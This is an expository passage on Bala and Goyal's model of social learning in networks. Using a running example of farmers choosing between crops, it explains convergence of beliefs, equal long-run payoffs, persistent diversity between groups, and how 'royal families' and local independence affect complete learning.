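This bound holds for very general priors but can be very loose. If every farmer starts with a belief of 0.45, the old crop leads by 0.50 − 0.49 = 0.01, so the bound implies only that the chance that nobody tries the new crop is at least 1%. The actual chance is 100%, because growing the old crop produces no evidence that could close the gap.

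*Bandit Social Learning* also says that Bala and Goyal make strong assumptions about beliefs, which would essentially make greedy choice work well in a queue of customers too. This is a fair description of their positive results, which rely on an endless supply of sufficiently optimistic agents. In a queue of such people, someone would always be willing to try an unpopular product again. The customers in *Bandit Social Learning* don't include an endless supply of such optimists, because they all start from the same reviews and their estimates can differ from the average ratings only by a limited margin.

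### Rules that work alone and rules that work in company

A rule can also do well in a group and badly alone, so judging a society by testing its members one at a time is risky. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2010), in *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink*, studied this in finite networks of agents who share their results with their neighbours. In the problems they considered, any action can fail, and no finite amount of evidence settles which is best. They counted a rule as successful if the probability of choosing a best action approaches 1 in the long run.

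Suppose two doctors each have a favourite treatment. Each usually prescribes whichever treatment has the better record, but now and then goes back to the favourite, less and less often. A doctor working alone whose favourite is the worse treatment may see the better one fail early and never try it again. If the doctors have different favourites and share their results, both treatments stay in use and both doctors can learn which is better. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues proved that some groups of this kind succeed in any connected network, even though no member would reliably succeed alone.

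The reverse can happen with agents who experiment at random and do so less as evidence comes in. Alone, such an agent may cut back at the right rate, experimenting often enough to find the best action but rarely enough to use it almost all the time. In a group, results arrive faster. If every agent responds by cutting back too soon, they can all settle on a worse action, even though each would have found the best one alone.

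Under another rule they studied, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the total reward the agent has seen from it so far. Under mild conditions, agents who use this rule succeed alone and in any connected group of their own kind. They can fail among agents of other kinds, because many neighbours using a poor action can give it a higher total than a better action that few use.

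Mayo-Wilson and colleagues point out that Bala and Goyal's myopic agents would not reliably find the best action on their own. The agents also fail to meet any of the paper's standards for success in groups, because those standards apply to finite networks, where some risk of failure always remains. They can succeed only in particular settings, so their success depends on the combination of rule, priors and network rather than on the rule alone.

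### Agents programmed to explore

Engineers who design software agents can build exploration in. A standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each action by its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. In the version that Kolla and colleagues adapted for networks, the bonus is √(2 ln t ÷ m), where t is the current round and m is the number of results the agent has seen for that action, including its neighbours' results. While an action goes unused, m stays the same and t grows, so the bonus slowly rises until the agent tries the action again. In Bala and Goyal's model, by contrast, farmers can abandon the new crop for good.

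This works well in a complete network, where the agents share the exploring and their total regret is about that of one agent alone. It works badly in a large star, where the hub sees so many results that it quickly identifies the worse action and stops using it. The outer agents then get hardly any evidence about that action from the hub, so each has to test it alone.

Kolla and colleagues simulated agents choosing between two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, over 100,000 rounds. In a star of five agents, the hub used the worse action 66 times on average and each outer agent used it 448 times. In a star of 350, the hub used it once and each outer agent 513 times, so the hub's better information did not reduce how much the others explored.

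Even so, using the worse action 513 times loses only about 103 successes, while an agent stuck on it for all 100,000 rounds would lose 20,000. Exploring is therefore better unless a greedy agent's chance of getting stuck is below about half a percent.

A proposed remedy is a rule called Follow Your Leader. The hub applies the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm to everyone's results, and each outer agent copies the hub's previous choice. The whole star then has about as much regret from exploring as a single agent, plus an amount for each member that does not grow with time. The outer agents benefit from the information in the hub's choices, which Bala and Goyal's bounded Bayesians ignore. However, the rule does not protect them if the hub chooses badly.

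In other networks, the method needs a dominating set, a group of leaders such that every other agent is next to at least one leader. A star needs only its hub, while a circle of six needs two leaders on opposite sides. The guaranteed limit on regret grows with the number of leaders, not the number of agents, so a few well-placed hubs can keep it low.

Follow Your Leader requires agents to cooperate. Celis and Salehi (2018), in *Lean From Thy Neighbor*, studied an agent that tries to minimise only its own regret and cannot control its neighbours. Their agent also uses UCB and treats neighbours' results as its own. Each time a neighbour tries an inferior action, the agent has less need to test that action itself, so the upper bound on its regret falls. If even one neighbour keeps exploring at random, at a rate that does not decline too quickly, the agent's regret stops growing. In a complete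 network of b agents who all use the method, each has about 1/b of the regret it would have alone. A central controller could not improve on this by more than a constant factor, because b agents produce only b times as many results.

Celis and Salehi contrast this with earlier work on greedy learners in networks, including Bala and Goyal's, which is about whether agents ever reach the best action, not how much they lose on the way. They also note that neighbours who always choose the same action are little help. Farmers who have gone back to the old crop for good are an example.

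Even a finite, connected society of otherwise myopic farmers would be certain to find the better crop eventually if one farmer kept returning to the new crop, however rarely, and never stopped for good. The farmers who observe this one would see an unlimited number of results. If the crop is good, their beliefs would approach certainty and they would eventually plant it every season. The farmers who observe them would then learn the same thing, and so on through the network.

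## Why connected agents end with equal payoffs, and when they still choose differently

Bala and Goyal proved that, with probability one, all the agents in a connected network end up with the same expected payoff. This holds even when no farmer is committed to retrying the new crop, because good results that continue forever must spread through the network. If some farmers grow a crop that succeeds 60% of the time forever, others linked to them by chains of observation cannot stay forever with one that succeeds half the time.

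The proof first shows that beliefs settle. It then compares an agent with one of its neighbours and extends the comparison along chains of neighbours.

### Why beliefs settle down

A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given the evidence so far, always equals its present value. A gambler's wealth in a series of fair bets is an example.

A lone farmer's belief is a martingale from the farmer's own point of view. At a belief of 0.45, the farmer gives the new crop a 0.49 chance of success and a 0.51 chance of failure. A success would raise the belief to about 0.551, and a failure would lower it to about 0.353. Weighted by their chances, these average 0.45, the current belief. If the farmer expected the next harvest to raise the belief on average, the belief should already be higher.

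By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale that stays between fixed limits approaches some final value with probability one. Bala and Goyal apply this theorem to each agent's belief, which is a probability and so stays between 0 and 1.

Bala and Goyal's proof needs a small repair. It treats an agent's belief as the probability that a perfect Bayesian would hold after seeing the neighbours' actions and results. But a perfect Bayesian would usually learn from the neighbours' choices too, and the model's agents don't. The conclusion still holds because there is another martingale that doesn't depend on why anybody chose a crop.

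Suppose the new crop is good, and consider a farmer's odds that it is bad. A success multiplies these odds by 2/3 and a failure multiplies them by 3/2. Since a good crop succeeds with probability 0.6, the average multiplier is:

0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1

A harvest of the old crop leaves the odds unchanged. So the odds against the truth are a martingale, regardless of what the neighbours plant or why.

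To see why these odds must settle, imagine a trader dealing in an asset whose price always equals them. The trader buys when the price is 1 or less (a belief of at least 0.5 that the crop is good), sells when it is 1.5 or more (a belief of at most 0.4), and then waits to buy again. Each completed round earns at least 0.5. The price can't go below zero, so the trader can't lose more than 1 on an asset still in hand. Since no strategy makes money on average in a fair game, the average number of completed rounds can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The farmer's belief therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.4 only a finite number of times. The same reasoning works for any two levels, so the belief can't keep swinging between them.

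The final belief need not be correct. If a crop is good and a lone farmer starts with a 0.55 belief that it is, the farmer has a 1/3 chance of becoming certain. Otherwise, the farmer gives up on the crop, and the belief stays at about 0.45.

### Learning from one's own action and a neighbour's

Each agent chooses from a finite number of actions over infinitely many periods, so it must use at least one action infinitely often. Any such action must have the highest expected payoff at the agent's final belief. If another action were strictly better at that belief, it would also be better at all beliefs close enough to it, and the agent would eventually stop using the worse action.

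An agent who keeps taking an action also learns its true average payoff. By the law of large numbers, the share of successes approaches the true success rate as the number of trials grows. A farmer who keeps planting a good new crop will see it succeed in about 60% of seasons, which rules out the state in which it would succeed in 40%. If there are more than two possible states, the agent rules out all those in which the action would have a different average payoff. The agent can still be wrong forever about actions that are no longer used.

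Suppose farmer B observes farmer A, who grows a good new crop forever. B sees every harvest and so learns the crop's true success rate as surely as A does. B also knows the old crop's payoff, and a myopic agent with this knowledge cannot keep choosing the old crop.

The same argument works for any pair of actions. An agent who watches a neighbour forever learns the true payoffs of their own action and the one the neighbour keeps using. If the neighbour's action had a higher payoff, the agent would switch to it. In the long run, therefore, an agent does at least as well as every neighbour they observe.

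If B observes A but A does not observe B, A can end with a lower payoff than B. Suppose A observes nobody, B observes A, and both start with a belief of 0.55 that a new crop is good, which it is. If A's first harvest fails and B's succeeds, A gives up the new crop. B has seen one success and one failure, so B's belief is still 0.55 and B continues, with a 1/3 chance of never giving up. The chance that A stays with the old crop and B grows the better one for ever in this way is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.08.

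### From pairs to a whole network

If A and B observe each other, each must do at least as well as the other, so they do equally well. The argument also works when no two agents observe each other. If six farmers are arranged in a circle and each observes only the next one clockwise, the first does at least as well as the second, the second at least as well as the third, and so on round to the sixth, who does at least as well as the first. All six must therefore do equally well.

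In any connected network, chains of observation run both ways between any two agents, so all agents must earn the same payoff in the long run. This also holds in an infinite society, because each chain is finite.

If two farmers who cannot see each other both start at 0.55 and the crop is good, the chance that one keeps growing it while the other abandons it for ever is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 44%. In a connected network, the chance of such a permanent split is zero.

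When no two actions have the same payoff, agents can have equal payoffs only if they all use the same action. Bala and Goyal call this outcome social conformism in the abstract of their 1998 article. The farmers' two crops always have different payoffs, because the new one succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time and the old one 50%. A connected society of farmers must therefore end up growing the same crop.

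Dastranj Tabrizi's lecture slides, *Diffusion And Learning In Networks* (2015), give a short version with two actions. One action always pays 1, while the other pays 2 with an unknown probability p and otherwise pays nothing. Unless p is 1/2, everyone in a connected part of the network chooses the same action after some date. A single date for everyone requires a finite number of agents. In an infinite society, each agent eventually settles on an action, but at any date some agents may not have settled yet.

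### What equal payoffs leave open

Everyone may end up with the lower payoff. The theorem rules out a society in which some farmers grow a good new crop forever while others never do, but not one in which everyone abandons it.

Beliefs can also differ forever. Two farmers who go back to the old crop with beliefs of 0.45 and 0.35 get the same payoff but never agree about the new crop.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. The proof would still hold if the new crop's possible success rates were 0.501 and 0.499 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, but a farmer would then need about 50,000 harvests of a good crop, on average, to shift the odds as far as one success shifts them in the running example. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* shows that everyone in a connected network learns at the same rate, and that this rate has an upper bound. But the agents in that model receive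 private signals whatever they choose, so the result does not carry over to farmers whose evidence depends on what they plant.

### When tastes differ

The comparison between neighbours assumes that an action is worth the same to both. Suppose A, B and C live along a road, so that B observes the other two and they observe only B. The new crop is good, but it needs extra labour, which lowers its value to B by the equivalent of 0.15 of a harvest each season. Even a good new crop is then worth only 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 to B, so B always grows the old one. A and C have no such loss. A starts with a belief of 0.55 and C with 0.45.

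A has a 1/3 chance of keeping the new crop for ever. If that happens, B learns from A's harvests that the crop is good but rightly declines to grow it. C sees only B's field, so C learns nothing about the new crop and stays with the old one. A's long-run payoff is then 0.6 and C's is 0.5, even though they have the same tastes and live in a connected network.

Bala and Goyal note in a footnote that their results still hold if, for each set of tastes, the agents who share it form a connected network among themselves. A and C would need to observe each other, either directly or through farmers who share their tastes.

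This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. If the extra labour reduced B's payoff by only 0.05 of a harvest, a good new crop would be worth 0.55 to B, and B would plant it once at least 75% sure it was good. Watching A forever would make B that sure, and C would then learn from B's harvests.

Bala and Goyal (2001) later found, in *Conformism and diversity under social learning*, that whether technologies with different payoffs can coexist depends on how people interact and how much their preferences differ. Cunha and Monte (2023), in *Diversity Fosters Learning in Environments with Experimentation and Social Learning*, describe the model as having two types of agent, and say that whether agents end up with the best action for themselves depends on their connections.

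Varied tastes can also help people learn. A farmer who enjoys growing the new crop, and plants it whether it is good or bad, keeps supplying evidence to anyone watching. Farmer B does the opposite, which keeps evidence from others. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) studies two groups who face different costs for a risky action. In that model, homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, can help or hinder long-run learning.

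Cunha and Monte study forward-looking agents who each see the choice, but not the payoff, of one randomly chosen person per period. They explain that in earlier models by Aoyagi and Camargo, where everyone has the same tastes, all agents settle on one action, which may be the wrong one. When tastes vary enough, some people are always close to indifferent between the actions. The long-run share of people choosing each action then differs between states of the world, so agents who know how tastes vary can work out the state from these shares. Bala and Goyal's agents could not learn this way, because they infer nothing from others' choices.

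### Two equally good crops

Connected agents with the same tastes must receive the same payoff, but they may choose different actions if those actions have equal payoffs. Bala and Goyal studied this using an example in which farmers choose between two new crops, with no old crop to fall back on. Each crop is either good, with a success rate of π, or bad, with a success rate of 1 − π, where π is between 1/2 and 1. Both crops are good, but the farmers do not know this. The crops' qualities are independent, so a harvest of one is no evidence about the other.

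Each farmer plants whichever crop seems more likely to be good. If L is crop 1's successes minus failures, less the same count for crop 2, then a farmer chooses crop 1 when:

(prior odds that crop 1 is good ÷ prior odds that crop 2 is good) × (π ÷ (1 − π))^L > 1

The society has two groups of k + 1 farmers. Initially, everyone in the first group favours crop 1 and everyone in the second favours crop 2. Farmers observe everyone in their own group. In each group, η boundary farmers also observe all η boundary farmers in the other group. Bala and Goyal call η the degree of integration. When η = 1, a single pair of farmers connects the groups. When η = k + 1, the two groups form one complete network.

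Bala and Goyal proved that there is a positive probability that each group keeps its own crop for ever if:

k − η + 1 > η ÷ (2π − 1)

The left-hand side is the number of farmers in each group who observe only their own group. On average, one planting of a good crop yields 2π − 1 successes minus failures. Multiplying both sides by 2π − 1 gives (k − η + 1)(2π − 1) > η. So the farmers who observe only their own group must produce more net successes per season, on average, than the η farmers on the other side could produce if all their harvests succeeded.

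With k = 9 and π = 0.75, each group has ten farmers and the condition becomes 10 − η > 2η, which holds when η is 1, 2 or 3. The table shows how the evidence available to a boundary farmer changes with η, as long as both groups keep their original crops.

| η | Plots of own group's crop seen | Plots of other crop seen | Average lead gained by own crop per season | Does Bala and Goyal's condition hold? |
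|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 3.0 | No |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | No |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |

### Why the boundary can hold

A farmer on the boundary between two groups keeps seeing good results from the other group's crop, but sees even more from their own group's crop. Unless an early run of bad luck reverses this, the evidence for their own group's crop remains stronger.

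To prove this, Bala and Goyal choose a set of harvest sequences that has positive probability and check that nobody would switch. In these sequences, the boundary farmers on both sides succeed in every season up to some date T, and in at least half of their seasons after that. The other farmers' successes never fall below half of their harvests, and after T the number of successes stays close to its expected value.

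By the law of the iterated logarithm, one farmer's successes in t seasons stay, in the long run, within roughly √(2tπ(1 − π) log log t) of the average, πt. With π = 0.75 and t = 1,000, that is about 27 successes either side of 750. This margin grows more slowly than t, while the average lead of a group's own crop grows in proportion to t. The boundary therefore depends on good luck only for a limited time.

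The condition is stricter than necessary because it allows for the possibility that the farmers across the boundary always succeed, when they also fail 25% of the time if π = 0.75. On average, a boundary farmer's own crop gains (k + 1 − η)(2π − 1) net successes on the other crop each season, which is positive for any η up to k. If every harvest in the first few seasons succeeds, each group's crop builds up a lead with its own boundary farmers, and there is a positive chance that neither lead ever disappears. So lasting diversity is possible even when η = 9 in the table, where only one farmer in each group does not look across.

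When diversity lasts, the boundary farmers eventually learn that both crops are good. They don't switch, because each remains slightly more confident about the crop they grow. Farmers behind the boundary never see the other crop, so their belief about it never changes, even though the society is connected.

With different luck, the same society can settle on one crop. If a boundary farmer switches, everyone in that farmer's group starts to see results from the other crop, which might persuade those behind the boundary to switch too.

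### Full integration

Bala and Goyal proved that when everyone observes everyone, all the farmers are certain to choose the same crop from some date onwards. They all have the same evidence and differ only in their priors. Both groups plant the same crop if the evidence strongly favours it, but if the evidence is nearly balanced, each group plants the crop it initially favoured.

In the balanced case, k + 1 farmers grow each crop and both crops are equally good, so the difference L changes at random with no tendency to rise or fall. A random walk like this eventually leaves any finite range, so at some point L becomes large enough for one group to switch. If everyone then grows crop 1, its successes tend to push L further up because the crop is good. Bad luck might bring L back into the balanced range, but each time L leaves there is a positive chance that it never returns, so eventually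 it stays out.

The change can happen quickly in a complete network. Suppose π = 0.75 and each of the 20 farmers assigns a probability of 0.7 to their own group's crop being good and 0.3 to the other group's crop being good. In a complete network, the chance that the groups still plant different crops after one season is about 21%. If only one pair of farmers connects the groups, the chance that nobody switches in that season is about 96%.

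Farmers are certain to end up growing the same crop only if at least one crop is good. If both were bad, whichever crop everyone grew would tend to lose its lead, and farmers would keep switching between the two, though their long-run expected payoffs would still be equal.

In *Conformism and diversity under social learning*, the working paper behind the 2001 article, Goyal and Bala (1998) focused on the contrast between public information and separate groups. They concluded that two technologies can coexist if people interact more intensely within groups than across them.

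### How often diversity lasts

A positive probability can still be very small, so Bala and Goyal also simulated societies of 20 farmers with different degrees of integration and found that diversity became rarer as η rose. The pattern was the same when harvests followed a normal distribution instead of being successes or failures. They attribute it to farmers on either side of the boundary having increasingly similar evidence as more of them look across it, which makes them more likely to choose the same crop.

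For a given η, diversity was more common when π was lower, even though their condition becomes harder to meet as π falls. With k = 9 and π = 0.6, the condition holds only for η = 1. But a lower π also makes each harvest less informative, so the groups' initial disagreement lasts longer. With the beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 used above, a farmer switches when the other crop is two net successes ahead if π = 0.75, but only when it is five ahead if π = 0.6. The simulations therefore give a better idea of how common diversity is than the condition does.

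Diversity can also persist without two clearly separated groups. In another simulation, Bala and Goyal placed 400 farmers on a 20 × 20 grid, where each observed the eight surrounding farmers. The farmers could choose an old crop with a success rate of 0.5 or one of three new ones, two with a rate of 0.60 and one with 0.55. The farmers' different priors made their first choices random, but clusters of the same crop soon formed. The less profitable crops disappeared, and the two best ones survived in separate areas.

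What farmers see at the boundaries between areas helps explain these clusters. A farmer on a straight edge sees six plots of the local crop, including their own, and three of the other, so evidence for the local crop tends to grow faster. At the corner of a square area, a farmer sees only four plots of the local crop and five of the other, so corners are less stable than straight edges.

Memory can affect which actions agents end up choosing. Bandyopadhyay, Roy and Sarkar (2009), in *On the One Dimensional Critical "Learning from Neighbours" Model*, studied agents on an infinite line who remember nothing from earlier periods. An agent keeps its action after a success, but after a failure it switches if the other action had a higher success rate that period among the agent and its two nearest neighbours. If the actions are equally good and the initial choices are random and independent, any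 given finite stretch of the line becomes almost certain to contain only one action in the long run.

A boundary between two long blocks of these agents is equally likely to move one place left or right. With a success rate of 0.75, it has about a 19% chance of moving in each direction per period. Past success does not make the boundary harder to move. But Bala and Goyal's farmers add each harvest to everything they have already seen. A boundary farmer on a line sees two plots of the local crop and one of the other, so the local crop's lead tends to grow and there is a positive chance that the boundary never moves.

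## Why some networks find the better option and others abandon it

If the new crop is good, a connected society ends up either growing it everywhere or abandoning it everywhere. Learning is complete if, with probability one, every agent uses only optimal actions in the long run, and incomplete if agents have a positive probability of settling on a worse action.

Any finite society can have enough bad luck to abandon a good crop, so Bala and Goyal look for complete learning in infinite societies. Their first example shows that even an infinite society can abandon a good crop after infinitely many farmers have tried it and succeeded.

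### Five farmers whom everyone watches

Farmers live along an endless road, one at each whole number. Each sees the farms on either side, and everyone also sees farms 1 to 5. Bala and Goyal call a small group that everyone observes, like these five farmers, the royal family. The new crop is good, so with the running example's numbers it succeeds with probability 0.6. Every farmer's prior belief that it is good lies between 0.5 and 9/13 (about 0.69), so they all plant it in the first season.

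All five royal harvests could fail, with a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. Every other farmer would then see these five failures and at most three successes, their own and those of their two neighbours. Failures would outnumber successes by at least two, which would multiply the odds that the crop is good by 4/9 or less. A belief of 9/13 corresponds to odds of 9 to 4, so anyone who started with a lower belief would now think the crop more likely bad than good. From the second season onwards, everyone would plant the old crop.

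Outside the royal family, 60% of the first season's harvests succeeded. Anyone who could see them all would know the crop was good. But each farmer sees at most eight farms, including the same five that everyone sees.

If the farmers stop watching the royal family and see only their own and adjacent farms, learning is complete. Bala and Goyal conclude that extra links can lower a society's long-run welfare, even though each link gives somebody more evidence. Links can also reduce exploration in Manso and Pourbabaee's *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022), but there the reason is that agents free-ride on one another's discoveries. Farmers in the royal family example never hold back in the hope that someone else will explore.

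How much harm a royal family does depends partly on its size. With only three royals, three local successes could always cancel three royal failures. An endless road has infinitely many stretches where every harvest succeeds for the first ten seasons, or the first thousand. Some farmers would therefore see enough successes to keep growing the crop however the royals' harvests turned out, and learning would be complete.

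With five royals, the network abandons the good crop only if all five fail in the first season. If at least one succeeds, their failures outnumber their successes by at most three, and the luckiest farmers elsewhere keep planting the crop. After that, the royals' failures cannot accumulate fast enough to discourage those farmers, partly because the royals stop planting the crop themselves when their results are poor. The risk of abandoning the good crop is therefore 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

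Now suppose everyone starts at 0.55, so one net failure makes a farmer quit. The whole society quits after one season if the royals' failures outnumber their successes by four or more.

| Number of royals | Chance that everyone quits after the first season |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 5.7% |
| 50 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

The risk rises at first because the royals' results increasingly outweigh the three local ones. It then falls because a large sample of harvests from a good crop is unlikely to be so misleading. For families of ten or more, bad luck in later seasons adds to these figures.

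Bala and Goyal also simulated societies of 100 agents with between one and ten royals. The probability of incomplete learning was as high as 0.2, and among the smaller royal families it tended to rise with the family's size. Failure can be this common partly because a society of 100 has few places where lucky local results could outweigh bad ones from the royals, whereas an infinite line of agents has infinitely many.

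Real farmers may watch a few large farms or research laboratories as well as their neighbours. Bala and Goyal also give the examples of shoppers who talk to friends but all read the same one or two consumer magazines, and researchers who follow their own specialism and the leading figures in the wider subject. A project described by the Keynes Fund later tested learning in such a network in a laboratory experiment.

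A royal family can also mislead more sophisticated agents. The supplement to *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2015) gives an example with forward-looking agents who draw full inferences from what others do. Each agent receives a private signal of limited strength and sees only their neighbours' actions. If every member of a large royal family receives a misleading signal, the whole society can copy the family's mistake for ever.

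### Why it helps to make mistakes separately

If three farmers each start at 0.55 and can't see one another's fields, each abandons a good new crop with probability 2/3. The chance that all three abandon it is (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

If the farmers can all see one another's fields, they always share the same belief, so if they give up the crop, they do so at the same time. The chance that this happens is about 0.54. Each farmer's chance of abandoning the crop has fallen from 0.67 to 0.54, but the chance that nobody is left growing it has risen from 0.30 to 0.54.

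In a connected society, the second risk matters more. If even one farmer never gives up a good crop, the equal-payoff theorem implies that all the others eventually earn as much. Having many farmers whose bad luck is unrelated therefore helps.

Bala and Goyal call two agents locally independent if the sets of people they observe do not overlap. Each agent's set includes the agent, so neither of two locally independent agents can observe the other. Two farmers who never see each other's fields are still not locally independent if they both read about the same research station.

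On a circle of six, farmers on opposite sides are locally independent because each sees three farms, none of which the other sees. No two farmers are locally independent in a star, where everyone sees the hub, or in a complete network, where everyone sees every farm. On the endless road without a royal family, farmers 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on are all locally independent of one another, but adding a royal family leaves no locally independent pairs.

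The abstract of the 1998 article singles out local independence as a property that Bala and Goyal found "greatly facilitates social learning".

### The chance that somebody never gives up

The proof has to show that an optimistic farmer has at least some fixed, positive chance of growing a good crop for ever, whatever the rest of the society does. This looks difficult because the farmer's evidence depends on what the neighbours plant, and their choices depend on people further away.

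Bala and Goyal avoid the difficulty by treating each farm's results as a list fixed in advance. The first entry is the result of the farm's first planting of the new crop, the second is the result of its second planting, and so on. Other farmers can affect whether and when a farm uses the next entry, but not what that entry is.

In the running example, the chance that a good crop's failures on one farm ever outnumber its successes is 2/3. So there is a 1/3 chance that a farm's list never has more failures than successes at any point, however far down the farmer gets. If this is true of a farmer's own list and those of both neighbours, the evidence the farmer sees can never be negative on balance. A farmer who starts at 0.55 then never gives up. The lists are independent, so this happens with probability at least:

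λ = (1/3)³ = 1/27

If two farmers are locally independent, these lucky events depend on entirely different lists, so the events are independent. The farmers' choices may still depend on each other, because influence can pass between them along chains of neighbours.

With n locally independent optimists, the chance that none of them has this luck is at most (1 − λ)ⁿ. If even one does, that farmer grows the good crop for ever, and in a connected society everyone ends up with the same payoff. This gives the main result, Theorem 4.1 in the 1996 version:

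probability that anyone settles on a worse action ≤ (1 − λ)ⁿ

In an infinite society with infinitely many locally independent optimists, the right-hand side is zero and learning is complete.

In a circle of 300 farmers who all start at 0.55, choosing every third farmer gives n = 100 locally independent farmers. The chance that the society abandons a good crop is then at most (26/27)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.023. With 600 farmers, it is at most about 0.0005.

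Stronger initial beliefs reduce the bound quickly. A farmer whose initial belief is 0.65 gives up only after two net failures, so the lowest points of the three lists can add up to one net failure. This raises λ from 1/27 to 1/9. The table shows what happens on circles of 30 and 300 when everyone has the same prior.

| Prior belief | λ | Bound with 30 farmers | Bound with 300 farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
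| 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.023 |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.000008 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.0005 | practically zero |

Optimists can be a small minority, because the bound depends on the number of locally independent optimists, not their share of the population. The other farmers can be pessimists, and each can observe any finite number of people. If one farmer in every thousand along the endless road starts at 0.55 and the rest start at 0.45, the society is still certain to adopt a good crop eventually.

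### The general version and the simulations

The general model can have several actions and many possible states, so Bala and Goyal first prove a lemma to use in place of the count of successes and failures. As an agent repeats an action, the evidence for a false state relative to the true one may rise for a while but eventually shrinks, or it stays level if the action's outcomes are equally likely in both states. With probability one, this relative evidence has a finite maximum.

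Bala and Goyal choose a cap, σ, high enough that, with some positive probability δ, the evidence from one person's results stays below it for every action and every false state. If an agent observes at most K people, including themselves, and there are |X| actions, then with probability at least δᴷ the evidence for any false state never exceeds σ to the power K|X|. In that case, an agent whose prior belief in the true state is strong enough to withstand that much contrary evidence uses only optimal actions for ever. In the running example σ is 1 and δ is 1/3, so any prior above 0.5 is strong enough.

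The limit K applies only to the locally independent optimists, and it can rise slowly from one to the next. With priors of 0.55, an optimist who sees K farms has at least a (1/3)ᴷ chance of never being discouraged. Learning is complete if these chances add up to infinity over the sequence of optimists. They do if, for example, the limit grows in proportion to the logarithm of the optimist's place in the sequence, reaching 6 farms for the thousandth optimist and 12 for the millionth.

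Bala and Goyal simulated circles of different sizes, with each agent seeing the two beside it, to measure how quickly the risk of failure falls as the number of agents grows. If the probability of failure declines exponentially, its logarithm plotted against the number of agents is a straight line. A straight line fit the simulations very well, with an R² (1 is a perfect fit) above 0.99 when outcomes were successes or failures and between 0.94 and 0.98 when they followed a normal distribution.

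They say this suggests the bound is tight. It supports the exponential form, but a straight line would fit just as well if the true risk were much smaller than the bound or fell much faster. For three farmers on a circle who start at 0.55, the bound is 26/27, or 0.96, while the actual risk is 0.54. The bound is more useful for showing that the risk disappears in large societies than for estimating it in small ones.

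### A few people who are almost certain

In a network with a royal family, a locally independent group can contain at most one agent, so the bound never falls below 1 − λ. Bala and Goyal therefore looked for other conditions that would guarantee learning.

One way to ensure complete learning, even with a royal family, is for everyone to observe at most K people and for priors to come arbitrarily close to certainty. For every possible state and any level of confidence short of certainty, someone must start out at least that confident that the state is the true one.

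Their proof again caps the bad news an agent might see. For any probability below one, they can set the cap high enough that the agent's bad news stays under it with at least that probability, and then find an agent whose prior is strong enough to withstand that much bad news. The argument is shorter for the farmers. A lone farmer's risk of abandoning a good crop is less than one divided by the prior odds in its favour, which is 1/99 for a farmer who is 99% sure that the crop is good. The same limit holds whoever else the farmer watches, because the odds against the truth are still a martingale.

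One farmer who is 99% sure limits a connected society's risk of abandoning a good crop to about 1%, and one who is 99.9% sure limits it to about 0.1%, even if the society is finite and has a royal family. In an infinite society whose members' priors come arbitrarily close to certainty, the risk is smaller than any positive number, so it is zero.

If the new crop is bad, the enthusiast eventually finds out. Someone who starts out 99% confident in it gives up once failures outnumber successes by 12. For someone learning alone, this takes 60 seasons on average and loses them the equivalent of six harvests.

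Bala and Goyal acknowledge that the condition is strong, because a single very confident agent does virtually all the learning for the society. No finite society can satisfy it exactly, since someone would have to start out certain of the truth. Even if everyone is very optimistic, a royal family may still cause incomplete learning if all the priors stay below some limit short of certainty.

Suppose an uncertain action produces losses of any size. The losses follow an exponential distribution, in which small ones are common and very large ones rare, and they average 1 if the action is good and 2 if it is bad. The safe action always loses 1.5. A loss close to zero, the best possible result, at most doubles the odds that the uncertain action is good, but a loss of 20 divides those odds by about 11,000.

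Each agent sees three local results and those of one royal. If the royal loses 20, even the best possible local results can multiply the odds that the action is good by only 2³ = 8, so even agents who started out 99.9% sure that it was good abandon it. When the action is good, the chance of a loss that large is only about two in a billion, but complete learning requires a chance of zero. Bala and Goyal use an example of this kind to show that even one royal can prevent complete learning, however high the limit on agents' initial confidence.

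### Results that can be extremely good

The conclusion is different if good news can be arbitrarily strong. Bala and Goyal say that an action generates unbounded positive information if there is no limit to how strongly a single result can favour the true state over the others. The running example doesn't satisfy this condition, because a success never multiplies the odds by more than 3/2.

Normally distributed yields do satisfy it. In the earlier example, where a good crop averages 6 tonnes per hectare and a bad one 4, five royal harvests of 3 tonnes together divide the odds that the crop is good by about 148. One harvest of 15 tonnes cancels all five by multiplying the odds by the same factor. If the crop is good, only about three harvests in a million are at least that large, but on an endless road infinitely many farmers have one in the first season.

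Farmers who all see the royals cannot be locally independent, so Bala and Goyal use a weaker requirement. Two agents outside the royal family are quasi-locally independent if the royals are the only people whom they both observe. Proposition 4.1 states that learning is complete in a connected society if:

- every optimal action generates unbounded positive information, and
- infinitely many agents are quasi-locally independent of one another, observe at most K people each, and start out optimistic enough to choose an optimal action.

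The proof is by contradiction. If learning is incomplete, there is a positive probability that it fails while the royals' bad news stays below some finite limit. But each of the infinitely many optimists has the same minimum chance of an excellent first result, followed by no serious run of bad luck among the people they see outside the royal family. These chances are independent given the royals' results, so at least one optimist is certain to be lucky enough. That person uses an optimal action for ever, and the rest of the society ends up doing equally well, so learning cannot have failed.

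Every optimist chooses an optimal action in the first season, before seeing any of the royals' results. An outstanding result therefore arrives no later than the royals' first bad results. If the optimists had waited to see how the royals did, many might never have tried the action.

Bala and Goyal say the result also applies to the exponential, Poisson and geometric distributions, provided the optimal action pays more in the true state than in any other. In the example of losses, the best result is a loss of zero, so there is a limit to how good the news can be but not to how bad.

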